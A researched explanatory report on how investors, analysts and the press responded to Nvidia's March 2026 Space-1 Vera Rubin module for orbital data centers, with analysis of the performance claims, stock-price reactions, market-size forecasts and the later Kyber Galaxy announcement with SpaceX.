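# Investor and industry reaction to Nvidia's March 2026 orbital data center announcement

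## What Nvidia announced in March 2026

On March 16, 2026, the American chip designer Nvidia announced a computer for use in space, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. Chief executive Jensen Huang presented it at GTC, Nvidia's conference in San Jose, California. In a press release the same day, Nvidia (2026) said the module was for satellites and orbital data centers, which consist of one or more solar-powered satellites carrying data-center computing hardware. The company gave no release date.

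### Chips, data centers and electricity

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which takes many simple calculations at once. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic in far larger amounts, so AI companies buy GPUs in bulk and install them in data centers, which are buildings that supply rows of computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud division is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years.

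These chips are used to train AI models and to run them. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its output is good enough to use. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies commonly charge by the token.

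Electricity limits how many tokens a data center can produce. Huang set out the reasoning for investors on February 25, 2026, in Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). (Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, hence the odd numbering.) Every data center has a maximum power supply, say 100 megawatts, or a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Its income then depends on how much the chips get out of that supply:

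income per second = power (watts) × tokens per joule × price per token

A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second. An operator who wants more income at a given price must buy more efficient chips or find more power. The argument helps Nvidia sell chips, which it advertises on performance per watt, but its customers do face the limit. "Everybody is power limited," Huang told the analysts. On the August call, he added that companies now have to secure land, power and a building shell two or three years ahead.

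Power is one of several shortages, though, and more electricity would not by itself produce more memory chips. On that August call, Goldman Sachs analyst Jim Schneider asked Huang to rank the constraints on Nvidia's growth, suggesting data-center power, memory chips and chip factories. Huang declined to rank them and said the whole supply chain was under strain.

Orbital data centers are a proposed way to get more power. They would collect sunlight in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground where most satellites are, without needing land or a connection to the electricity grid.

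### Two uses for a computer in orbit

Nvidia and its partners had two different jobs in mind for computers in space, and much of the coverage ran them together.

One job is to process the data that satellites collect. Imaging satellites produce enormous files, and sending all of them to the ground by radio takes time and bandwidth. A capable onboard computer can find a wildfire or an oil spill in an image and send down only that part. The hardware can be small, and Nvidia already sells a compact module for this kind of work.

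The other job is to move AI work now done on the ground into orbit. Someone types a question to a chatbot, the request goes up to a satellite, GPUs there run the model, and the answer comes back down. This work doesn't need to be done in space, so an operator would send it there only if electricity, cooling or building permission were cheaper or quicker to get in orbit than on Earth. It therefore has to compete with ordinary data centers on cost, and it would have to grow very large to matter to an industry that measures its power in gigawatts. A satellite that sorts its own photographs may be worth its cost with a single small processor, but investors couldn't learn from that what a gigawatt in orbit would cost.

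The trade press moved within a few lines from processing satellite data to relieving data centers on the ground. Payload's *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* attributed the module's importance to the mass of data that satellites send to Earth, then added that solar-powered processing in orbit would free up computing capacity on the ground. It would free only the capacity that satellite operators now use for their own data, which would not help a company that lacks the electricity to run a chatbot.

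Nvidia's March release emphasized processing satellite data. The company attributed demand to the growth of the commercial space industry, which needs "real-time data processing in orbit." It wrote that large language models could run "directly in space", but described them as analyzing streams of data from instruments there. The release did not mention a shortage of electricity on Earth, and solar power came up only once, in a quotation from a partner. The larger ambition also came from a partner, with Philip Johnston, chief executive of the startup Starcloud, speaking of making space an extension of the global cloud.

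Nvidia's March announcement did not present orbital data centers as an answer to AI's power problem. Nvidia itself made that argument on December 1, when it announced Kyber Galaxy, a compact space version of its ground server rack. It wrote that orbital data centers could use "abundant solar power" to take on inference work from Earth, and also listed processing Earth observation data as a use.

### The claim of 25 times an H100

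The most widely repeated figure compared the Rubin GPU on the module with the H100, an older Nvidia GPU. Nvidia wrote that the Rubin GPU delivers "up to 25x more AI compute for space-based inferencing."

This compares a single Rubin GPU with a single H100. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is two generations older than Rubin, with Blackwell in between. It is a natural baseline in one respect, because a Hopper chip had already flown on Starcloud-1, the startup Starcloud's first satellite. But for a customer choosing between chips in 2026, it makes Rubin look better than a comparison with Blackwell would. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) put the Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) and Blackwell at 10, using a compact number format that Nvidia designed for AI. By that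 measure, Rubin is about five times as fast as Blackwell.

The figure of 25 is also a maximum, because Nvidia said "up to", and the company did not say which model or test produced it. It also did not say whether the chip would reach that speed in orbit, where the satellite's power supply and cooling limit how fast it can run.

The release opens by describing the products as engineered for "size-, weight- and power-constrained environments," but it gives no size, weight, power consumption or price for Space-1. A satellite builder needs these figures first. Launch companies charge by mass, and the chip's power draw determines how large the solar panels and radiators must be, since nearly all of that power becomes heat. Without the figures, it is unclear whether a chip 25 times as fast would be a good purchase for use in orbit.

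SiliconANGLE noted that Nvidia's release did not give the number of processors in Space-1, but that a picture behind Huang on stage seemed to show two Vera Rubin chips. Each of those combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera CPU, the general-purpose processor that supplies them with data. The site suggested that there might be two because spacecraft often run the same calculation on two chips and compare the results to catch errors caused by radiation. If Space-1 works that way, half of its computing power goes to checking the other half. Nvidia had not confirmed the number of chips or the reason for it.

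The module's name also makes it easy to confuse with the Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's ground server rack, but the rack's performance figures don't apply to the module. Nvidia describes the rack as a single system with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A module with two Vera Rubin chips would have four GPUs, one-eighteenth as many.

### What was on sale, and who was buying

Under the heading "Availability" the release is brief and clear. Customers could buy three products on March 16:

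- IGX Thor, a ruggedized computer for demanding settings such as spacecraft, which can process sensor data on board;
- Jetson Orin, a smaller and more frugal module for satellites;
- the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU for data centers on the ground, which Nvidia promoted for searching archives of satellite images.

Nvidia's space computing release covered four products. One was for use on the ground, two were small computers suited to work on board a satellite, and only Space-1 offered data-center performance in orbit. Space-1 was not yet for sale and would follow "at a later date."

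Nvidia named six companies that "are using NVIDIA accelerated computing platforms", a phrase that could cover any of its products, in orbit or on the ground. Five of the six supplied quotations, which are more specific.

| Company | Business | Nvidia product in its quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux | Solar power and computing in space | Space-1 Vera Rubin Module |
| Axiom Space | Commercial space stations | No quotation |
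| Kepler Communications | Data network between satellites | Jetson Orin |
| Planet Labs | Daily images of the Earth | CorrDiff AI models; no specific chip |
| Sophia Space | Computing platforms in orbit for hire | Jetson Orin |
| Starcloud | Orbital data centers | None |

Of the six companies, only Aetherflux named Space-1. Its founder, Baiju Bhatt, said the module "delivers" AI in orbit, although Nvidia had none to sell. *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026), in the satellite-industry magazine Via Satellite, reported more precisely that Aetherflux *plans* to use it. Kepler's chief executive, Mina Mitry, talked about routing data around the company's own satellites, and Sophia's, Rob DeMillo, talked about adding AI to small, passively cooled computers. Both are real uses of Nvidia hardware in space, but neither needs Space-1. Starcloud had the most ambitious plans. Johnston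 promised "true hyperscale-class AI computing" in orbit for training as well as inference, but credited Nvidia without naming a product.

Some readers missed the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* (2026) carried the line "No release date yet" under its headline, but then said that six space companies were understood to have "already deployed the platform." These statements cannot both be true of the same product. The confusion probably came from the summary at the top of Nvidia's release, where one bullet point lists Space-1 with the two smaller computers and the next lists the six companies as users of Nvidia "platforms."

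The release contains no order, quantity, delivery date or contract value. It ends with legal text stating that many of the products described will come "on a when-and-if-available basis", that nothing in it is a promise, and that Nvidia accepts no liability for delay or failure to deliver. American companies routinely include such wording, so it doesn't signal special doubt about Space-1, but it does mean investors had no commitment from Nvidia to deliver the module.

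Nvidia is the best source on what it was selling at the time of the announcement, and the partners' quotations are fair evidence of what each company was willing to say publicly. Nvidia has a stake in its figure for the module's speed in orbit, and outsiders could not check that figure until someone had a module to test. The release gives no evidence on whether orbital data centers make money.

### Forty-three seconds of the keynote

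Huang spent 43 seconds of his keynote on Space-1, far less than the headlines suggested. In the transcript that Nvidia (2026) published, the passage runs from 1:45:40 to 1:46:23, about half of one percent of a keynote that lasts 2 hours, 18 minutes and 51 seconds.

Huang began by saying, "I'll spend very little time on this." He said that Nvidia's Thor chip had radiation approval and that its products were already used for imaging in satellites. He then described data centers in space as something still to come, calling them "obviously very complicated to do." Huang said Nvidia was "working with our partners on a new computer" and volunteered that cooling would be difficult. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, which leaves only radiation, "and so we have to figure out how to" cool the machines. He added that Nvidia had plenty of great engineers working on the problem.

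That is an admission that the design was unfinished, made on the day of the announcement by the person with the most reason to praise it. It deserves more weight than the 25-fold figure, since Nvidia gained nothing by making it. SiliconANGLE and Payload both reported it. (Nvidia's transcript has Huang saying that space has "no connection"; the two outlets heard "conduction", which is plainly the right word.)

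When Nvidia previewed Space-1 in March 2026, its business was in data centers on the ground. Just before turning to space, Huang spent five and a half minutes of the speech, including a company film, on DSX, Nvidia's system for designing and running those data centers so that they waste less power. Earlier, he had said that Nvidia's suppliers could now build thousands of Vera Rubin racks a week, enough for several gigawatts of data centers every month.

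### What Huang told investors

On the February 25 call, nineteen days before the keynote, analyst Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research asked Huang how feasible data centers in space were, over what time horizon, and what the economics looked like.

According to Nvidia's corrected transcript, Huang replied, "Well, the economics are poor today, but it's going to improve over time." Huang said that energy was abundant in space and there was room for large solar panels, but that heat was harder to deal with. The radiators would have to be "fairly large", and Huang ruled out liquid cooling because it is heavy and freezes. Huang also said conduction was the only way to lose heat in space, which is wrong; the physics in the keynote was correct. Huang did not give the time horizon Chkaiban had asked for or a cost figure, and did not say what would have to change for the economics to improve.

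Asked about data centers in space, Huang described their present economics as poor and spent the rest of his answer on satellite data. He called imaging "one of the best use cases" for GPUs in space. A satellite could combine views from different angles, sharpen them and remove noise, then discard everything until something interesting appeared. Sending petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of images to Earth for the same processing would be harder.

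Investors thus had Nvidia's own view of the business case almost three weeks before the announcement, and nothing in the March release contradicts it. That view is an opinion from February with no calculations to support it, and Huang has since resigned as CEO. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the company's first earnings call after the resignation, on November 17, and Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) followed the next morning.

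Investors can learn little more from Nvidia's financial reporting. In May, on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it would divide its revenue between Data Center and Edge Computing, which includes PCs, game consoles, robots and cars, among other devices. Nvidia doesn't report space revenue separately, so any sales to satellite companies are included in a larger total.

On the August 26 call, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, of which $89 billion came from data centers. Neither the executives nor the eight analysts who asked questions mentioned orbital data centers. The product was not yet on sale, and these calls deal mostly with what will affect results over the next few quarters, so the omission does not indicate that Nvidia had lost interest. Two days earlier, Nvidia had announced that the first satellite in Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation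 of AI computing satellites, would use a version of its ground-based Vera Rubin NVL72 rack adapted for orbit.

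## How the press and investors responded

Investors had almost no basis for valuing Nvidia's space business, because the company reported no space revenue and Huang had called the economics of data centers in orbit poor. To get around this, investment writers suggested treating Nvidia as a "pick-and-shovel" play, an investment in a company that supplies an industry's tools rather than in the companies competing within it. The phrase comes from gold rushes, when merchants could profit from selling tools even though most miners found nothing.

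### The pick-and-shovel argument

The argument, applied to space, is that many companies will try to run AI computers in orbit, and nobody knows which will succeed. Most may fail, but all of them need chips, so a company that sells chips to all of them gains whoever wins. An investor can buy that company's shares without choosing between startups.

Two articles on the American investment site 24/7 Wall St. in early April 2026 made versions of this case. Frenette, in *NVIDIA Chips are Going to Space. Could the Stock Be Next?*, wrote that Nvidia was "ready with the picks and the shovels that firms will surely scoop up." Frenette expected Elon Musk's SpaceX to go first and other technology giants, with plenty of cash, to follow. Duprey, in *Nvidia Heads to the Final Frontier*, relied on a forecast that the space economy would reach $1.8 trillion by 2035 and on Nvidia hardware already flying.

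Both writers were more cautious than their headlines. Frenette saw little excitement about orbital data centers in Nvidia's share price and didn't expect that to change until hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centers, began spending on satellites. Frenette called it "the trillion-dollar question" whether they would, and told investors to temper their expectations because construction on the ground was still at an early stage. Duprey called space revenue "negligible," cited radiation and regulation as obstacles, and advised readers to see space as an extension of Nvidia's main business.

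One strength of the argument is that Nvidia gets paid when it delivers the chips, whether or not the customer ever makes a profit. Some of these customers also have money to spend. Aetherflux, the only partner to name the Space-1 module in March, changed its name to Cowboy Space in May and raised $275 million, according to the industry website New Space Economy.

Companies that are still experimenting place small orders. Starcloud's first satellite carried one H100. New Space Economy considered Kepler the most concrete of the partners because it had disclosed numbers: 40 Jetson Orin modules on 10 satellites. Large repeat orders would have to come from an operator whose satellites earn enough to pay for the next batch, so Nvidia needs at least one operator to succeed, though it doesn't need to know which in advance.

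### How big the market might be

Duprey took the $1.8 trillion from the consulting firm McKinsey, which put the space economy at $630 billion in 2023. About $755 billion of the $1.8 trillion would be "backbone" spending on satellites, launches and other infrastructure. The remaining $1.035 trillion would be "reach", meaning business that space technology makes possible in other industries. Duprey wrote that Nvidia's products "slot directly into both layers."

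The forecast doesn't separate out computing in either layer, let alone computing in orbit. Most of the money would go to companies that have no reason to buy a GPU for a satellite. The forecast growth, from $630 billion to $1.8 trillion in twelve years, is also only about 9% a year, which is slow compared with the 65% Duprey gave for Nvidia's revenue growth.

The flight evidence has a similar gap. Planet Labs announced on April 7 that its Pelican-4 satellite had photographed an airport in Australia and identified the aircraft in the image using an onboard Jetson Orin. That is a real result for processing satellite data. Duprey's second example was Elytra, a spacecraft that Firefly Aerospace planned to equip with a Jetson for mapping the Moon. Duprey counted it among the "live demos" that reduce the technology's risk, though the same article gave its launch date as late 2026. Both examples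 also involve processing data collected in space rather than moving AI work there from Earth.

New Space Economy treated onboard analysis, spacecraft autonomy, ground processing of satellite images and large orbital data centers as separate markets with different buyers and risks. It expected Nvidia's near-term sales to come from satellites and ground systems, and pointed out that the company can sell to the space industry even if orbital data centers fail. This is probably the best form of the pick-and-shovel argument for owning Nvidia, because the company sells chips wherever the computing ends up, whether or not anyone builds a data center in orbit.

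### Whether buyers could choose other chips

Companies pursuing orbital data centers all need chips, but it is doubtful that they all need Nvidia's. Google designs its own AI processors, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and its Project Suncatcher is a research effort on solar-powered satellites that would carry them. If Google won the orbital market, Nvidia would not be supplying the main processors.

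Duprey also considered AMD, whose accelerators compete with Nvidia's on the ground. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to run code on its chips. Developers who have spent years writing for CUDA would have to adapt and retest their programs for AMD, so Duprey expected them to stay with Nvidia in space. New Space Economy agreed that CUDA could shorten the path from a laboratory model to a satellite, but noted that engineers would still have to do radiation testing, thermal design and flight qualification separately.

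This kind of lock-in is strongest for a small company with a few engineers and a lot of existing code. An operator running one AI model on thousands of identical satellites could spread the cost of rewriting its software over all of them, and might accept that cost to get a chip that is cheaper or uses less power. Buyers outside data centers sometimes choose Nvidia's competitors. On December 1, AMD's shares rose 8.4% after Waymo chose its processors for its robotaxis, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

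SpaceX matters most because its plans are the largest, and so far it has chosen Nvidia. Nvidia has said that SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, is building on Vera Rubin both on the ground and in orbit. SpaceX also helped design Kyber Galaxy. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 Takes GPU Computing Into Orbit With SpaceX* (2026), which reported the Kyber Galaxy launch in December, described SpaceX as a direct customer and said that the CUDA lock-in now extended to orbit.

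That is better evidence of demand than anything available in April, but it also changes the investment case. Investors were originally drawn by the prospect of Nvidia selling to many competing companies, so that no single failure would matter. If most of the demand comes from SpaceX, Nvidia's space sales depend on SpaceX's rockets, finances and willingness to wait for results. A customer of that size can also bargain hard over price or design its own chips, as Google did. Nvidia plans to spread the risk somewhat. The company said in its December release that its work with SpaceX would produce a reference architecture, a standard design that other space companies could build from.

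### How many systems would add 1% to Nvidia's revenue

Even large sales in orbit could be a small share of Nvidia's revenue, which was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, its last full reported year. One percent of that is about $2.16 billion, and Duprey put actual space revenue "well under" that without giving a source.

The number of systems needed to bring in that much depends on the price:

systems needed = 1% of annual revenue ÷ revenue per system

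The table uses a range of illustrative prices, not Nvidia's own, for a 72-GPU system such as Kyber Galaxy. The last column uses more recent sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, an annual rate of $463 billion.

| Assumed revenue per system | Systems to add 1% of fiscal 2026 revenue | Systems to add 1% at the latest quarterly pace |
|---|---|---|
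| $3 million | 720 | 1,544 |
| $5 million | 432 | 926 |
| $10 million | 216 | 463 |

At $5 million each, 432 systems would bring in $2.16 billion and contain about 31,000 GPUs, compared with the 2 million that Amazon's cloud division is adding. Launching that many data-center racks would be an enormous achievement for the space industry, but Nvidia took in $2.16 billion roughly every 41 hours last quarter. That amount is also smaller than the margin of error in Nvidia's revenue forecast. The company expects $130 billion in the current quarter, plus or minus 3% ($3.9 billion), according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

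In April, an investor might have thought 432 orbital systems a year enough to add 1% to Nvidia's revenue, but by November the number needed had more than doubled because sales on the ground had grown so fast. For orbital systems to supply a tenth of revenue at the latest pace, Nvidia would have to sell more than 9,000 a year at $5 million each, and all of them would have to be launched.

These are gross figures, and the gain to Nvidia could be smaller. If a company puts a rack in orbit that it would otherwise have installed in Texas, Nvidia still sells only one rack. Nvidia gains only if the customer couldn't have found power on the ground, or if the space version earns a higher profit. In its December release, Nvidia addresses the first case, describing new inference capacity "beyond the power and cooling requirements of Earth-based infrastructure." But a shortage of memory chips or factory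 capacity would limit both kinds of rack, so each one Nvidia sent to orbit would leave one fewer for customers on the ground.

### What the news coverage got wrong

General business coverage gave the space announcement about as much attention as Huang had. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026) opened with the sales forecast, moved on to new processors, and then added that Nvidia "even said it was developing chips for data centers in outer space." The word "developing" was accurate, and several more specialized outlets were less accurate.

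Reporters had the most trouble with availability. Tom's Hardware reported that six companies had already deployed the platform, and an investor who believed this would have wrongly concluded that Space-1 was bringing in money. *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers* (Shein, 2026) began with "The countdown is over", although Nvidia hadn't set a date for the orbital data-center hardware. ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers* (2026) said customers could expect the module "in the near future", but Nvidia had written "at a later date", which is vaguer and could mean years.

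*Nvidia unveils new computing platform aimed at orbital data centres* (Brown, 2026), an article on the investor site Stockhouse, made the opposite mistake. It said the six partners "plan to use" Nvidia's platforms, which was right for Space-1 but too cautious for the smaller computers.

Many reports, including Brown's and Duprey's, also changed the comparison with the H100 by applying the figure to the whole module instead of to one of its Rubin GPUs. *Nvidia Is Literally Out of This World* (Guilfoyle, 2026) also left out Nvidia's qualifier "up to."

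The idea that Nvidia was solving AI's electricity problem came partly from what writers added to its announcement. Duprey attributed to Nvidia the statement that the module would be "powered by solar energy for orbital data centers," but in the March release, the words about solar energy came from Aetherflux's founder. Brown described orbital data centers as a way to rely less on computing on the ground and use "space-based power", an aim that Nvidia didn't state until December. Readers could reasonably have mistaken a partner's ambition or a journalist's background knowledge for a forecast by Nvidia.

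Other sites did hardly any reporting of their own. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches space computing* and Intelligence Community News' *NVIDIA launches computing platforms into space* opened with Nvidia's text, nearly word for word. This kept the wording accurate, but it also means that the number of articles repeating the 25-fold figure is not evidence that anyone checked it.

Guilfoyle's column on the subscription site TheStreet Pro is one example of how the news reached people who trade shares. Its discussion of Nvidia was mostly about the sales outlook and AI agents, and it placed Huang in San Diego instead of San Jose, a minor error. On orbital data centers, it quoted Huang and then presented the news as support for a long-held recommendation of Rocket Lab, a launch company that was not among Nvidia's six partners. Guilfoyle disclosed owning shares in both Nvidia and Rocket Lab.

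### Nvidia's shares on March 16 and 17

Nvidia's share price rose 1.65% on the Monday Huang spoke and fell 0.70% the next day. It closed at $180.25 on Friday, March 13, $183.22 on Monday and $181.93 on Tuesday, according to TensorWave Stock Dashboard (2026).

Most shares rose that Monday, so Nvidia's raw gain is weak evidence of how investors viewed the company. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/16/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose 67.19 points to 6,699.38, and attributed the rise to falling oil prices. It was the market's best day since the war in Iran began. On Tuesday the index rose slightly again, to 6,716.09, according to MarketMinute (2026).

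Economists remove the market's influence by calculating an abnormal return, which is the stock's return minus the return that its usual relation to the market predicts:

abnormal return = stock's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

Beta is the percentage by which Nvidia's stock usually moves when the market moves 1%, so a beta of 2 means it usually moves twice as much as the market. Alpha is the stock's average daily change when the market is flat, and over two days it is small enough to ignore. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices. The estimates depend on the period and index they choose, so the table shows results for three values of beta.

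| Trading day | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return if beta is 1 | If beta is 1.5 | If beta is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 16 | +1.65% | +1.01% | +0.63% | +0.13% | −0.38% |
| March 17 | −0.70% | +0.25% | −0.95% | −1.08% | −1.20% |
| Sum, before rounding | +0.94% | +1.26% | −0.32% | −0.95% | −1.58% |

On Monday, Nvidia's stock did slightly better or slightly worse than the market, depending on the beta used. Over Monday and Tuesday together, it did worse than the market with all three betas. Tuesday belongs in the calculation because Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) carried Huang's forecast at 3:35 p.m. in New York on Monday, only 25 minutes before the market closed.

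None of these numbers is large for Nvidia. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) gives the stock's annualized volatility over 180 trading days as 0.3675. That implies a typical daily move of about 2.3%, found by dividing by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year. On six of the 13 trading days after the keynote, Nvidia's shares moved by more than Monday's 1.65%. They fell 4.16% on March 26 and rose 5.59% on March 31.

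A test based on this figure can detect only large reactions. Statisticians usually call a move unusual if it is about twice the typical size, which for Nvidia means about 4.6% in a day. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Share Price and News* (2026) put the company's market value at $4.42 trillion that week, so news would have to change that value by about $200 billion to stand out. Removing the market's share of the daily swings would lower this threshold somewhat. Investors could have decided on March 16 that orbital computing was worth $40 billion to Nvidia, a huge sum for an unfinished product, and the closing price would not have revealed it.

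### The $1 trillion outlook

Even a large share price move would have been hard to attribute to space, because Huang also raised his figure for chip orders in the same speech. A year earlier, he had seen $500 billion of orders for Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2026, and he now put the figure at at least $1 trillion through 2027. The increase is more than 200 times $2.16 billion, or 1% of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue.

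Part of the increase comes from adding another year, so only some of it surprised investors. Guilfoyle found that Huang's $1 trillion was 19.8% higher than the roughly $835 billion in revenue that Wall Street analysts expected from Nvidia over fiscal 2027 and 2028, even though Huang's figure covered only AI chips. The comparison probably overstates the surprise, because Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips before fiscal 2027 began. If Huang's total includes those earlier orders, it covers more than the analysts' two years.

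The keynote contained plenty of other news. Bloomberg highlighted Nvidia's push into general-purpose processors, which are Intel's main business, and chips based on technology from the startup Groq. Nvidia's running log of the speech (2026) also covered new graphics software for games and faster ways to process business data. J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026) reported trading volume nearly 18% above the three-month average. It attributed the day's gain to the keynote and Nvidia's new AI architectures, without mentioning space.

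Investors were not especially impressed by Nvidia's announcements. Moadel (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Rises as CEO Jensen Huang Takes the Stage at GTC Event* that the shares touched $188 on Monday, a gain of about 4%, before falling back. The forecast of $1 trillion in sales left the price roughly where the market alone would have taken it, so investors must have expected something like it or doubted it, or other news must have offset it. The 43-second passage about the orbital data center product, which had no release date, was unlikely to have a visible effect on the price.

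### Planet Labs as a test

Investors' reaction should be easier to see in a smaller company with less other news. Planet Labs, a publicly traded company and one of Nvidia's six partners, announced on March 16 that it would use Nvidia's platforms to cut the time for processing satellite images from hours to seconds. ISS Tracker reported that the company had also tested Nvidia's Thor module for use in space and planned to put it on its next generation of satellites.

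Planet's shares were up 7.5% on the afternoon of March 17, according to StockStory's *Why Is Planet Labs (PL) Stock Soaring Today* (2026). The S&P 500 gained only a quarter of a percent that day, so even with a beta of 3, the market would explain less than one percentage point of Planet's gain. The rest came from something specific to Planet or to companies like it.

StockStory offered two explanations for the 7.5% move in Planet's shares, the Nvidia partnership and anticipation of Planet's results, due two days later. The share price alone is not enough to tell their effects apart. The timing slightly weakens the partnership explanation, since Planet had announced the partnership the day before and investors had already had time to react. The 7.5% figure is also from the afternoon and could have changed by the close.

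Planet's shares moved much more after it reported results on March 19, rising 25.2% the next day. SatNews (2026) linked the rise to a backlog of nearly $1 billion in orders and to the company's plans for AI on board its satellites, including the work with Nvidia. Planet also reported its first full year of adjusted profit, so the AI plans were at most part of the reason.

Planet's share price would not have shown what investors thought of orbital data centers, even if nothing else had affected it. Planet was using Nvidia's technology, mostly existing products, to analyze its own satellite images faster, so investors who bought its shares were betting on satellite imagery.

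### The market's response to Kyber Galaxy

The December announcement looks like a better test of investor reaction. Nvidia published the Kyber Galaxy release at 5 a.m. New York time on December 1, well before trading began, and this time the company had a famous partner and based its case on solar power. Nvidia's shares rose 2.7% that day, while the S&P 500 rose 0.81%. The abnormal return was therefore about 1.9% with a beta of 1, or 1.1% with a beta of 2. Both are positive, unlike the two-day result in March, but smaller than a typical daily move for the stock that spring.

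The summary of *Supercomputer im Orbit* (2026), carried by the German site FinanzNachrichten.de, attributed strong gains in Nvidia's shares to the satellite system. American coverage gave other reasons. Kiplinger's *Stocks Rally, Nvidia Rises as Markets Feel for a Bottom* discussed Huang's testimony to Congress and a report that President Trump was seriously considering a government stake in Nvidia. It also noted that Nvidia's finance chief, Kress, had repeated the company's sales guidance at a conference. Xinhua mentioned the testimony and new AI models.

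Nvidia made at least four other announcements at the same early hour, covering American manufacturing, AI models, servers and a partnership with the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras shares rose 17.29%, so investors apparently thought the partnership mattered to Cerebras.

Nvidia's shares had also lost more than 25% in November, their worst month since April 2022, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *美股三大指数集体收涨 英伟达11月累跌超25%* (2026). They began to recover the day before Kyber Galaxy, gaining 1.37%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). But they fell during trading on December 2 while the S&P 500 rose, according to EconoTimes' *Dow and S&P 500 Rise as Nasdaq and Nvidia Decline* (2026).

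SpaceX, by then a listed company, has far more at stake in orbital data centers than Nvidia does, so if investors had become more hopeful about them on December 1, its shares should have gained at least as much as Nvidia's. They fell 0.3%. This isn't decisive, because SpaceX had other news as well. Investors had also known since August that a version of the NVL72 would fly on the first Starmind satellite, so much of the Kyber Galaxy news was no longer a surprise that would move share prices.

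One SpaceX supplier, Bloom Energy, did rise sharply that day, gaining 18.1% on reports that SpaceX would use its fuel cells to generate electricity on site at a data center in Texas. A Mizuho Securities analyst cited by Kiplinger said SpaceX had applied to install about 4.3 gigawatts of the fuel cells to help train AI models on the ground for the Starmind orbital computing network.

Lenders may be warier of the same plans than shareholders are. Techkoll's *Nvidia visar rymdanpassad AI-server som ska skjutas upp med Space X 2027* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article that cites The Decoder, reported that SpaceX's lenders want protection if chips pledged as loan collateral go into orbit. The report is second-hand, but the worry makes sense because a lender couldn't seize and sell GPUs in orbit if the borrower stopped paying, as it could with GPUs in Texas.

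## What research firms and executives said about orbital data centers

Much of the expert criticism in coverage of Nvidia's March announcement predated it. For example, an article at longform.social about Nvidia's space products cited the view of Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that orbital data centers are a waste of time and money. Ray had reached that view in February, about the industry in general. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Deutsche Bank had also made their best-known forecasts before Nvidia announced Space-1 on March 16. These arguments still apply to the companies Nvidia hopes to supply.

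### Musk, Bezos and Deutsche Bank on timing

Not long ago, talk of orbital data centers was an embarrassment in the data center business. Uptime Institute's *Data centers in space* (2025) describes a technology chief who predicted over cocktails, around 2015, that the industry would be building in space within a decade. The chief executive took him aside and told him to "keep it real", because such talk made the company look unserious. By late 2025, chief executives were making similar forecasts.

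Bezos, the founder of Amazon and of the rocket company Blue Origin, predicted that "giant gigawatt data centers" in orbit could cost less than those on Earth within 10 to 20 years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space", and that this would be true "within two years, three at the latest." LexisNexis' *Why does Elon Musk want to put AI data centers in space?* gives both forecasts. Musk's deadline falls between January 2028 and January 2029, at least six years before Bezos's range of about 2035 to 2045.

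SpaceX was more careful when it sold shares to the public. In its prospectus, it planned a first test of its orbital data centers by 2028, according to Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The article also cited a Reuters report that SpaceX was telling investors it hoped to do so by the end of 2027. Even on the faster schedule, SpaceX would have about a year to get from its first test to the cheapest AI computing anywhere. The prospectus date deserves more weight than a remark in Davos because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus.

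Deutsche Bank's December 15, 2025 note, *Data centers in space?* (Yu, Black and Ranjit, 2025), described the obstacles as "engineering constraints as opposed to physics." The bank found it encouraging that Google, OpenAI and Blue Origin all seemed to be exploring the idea. It expected small deployments in 2027–28 to test the technology and the economics. Constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites would follow no earlier than the 2030s, and only if the early missions worked. According to *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit* (2026), the bank expected orbital data centers to "reach close to parity" on cost well into the 2030s.

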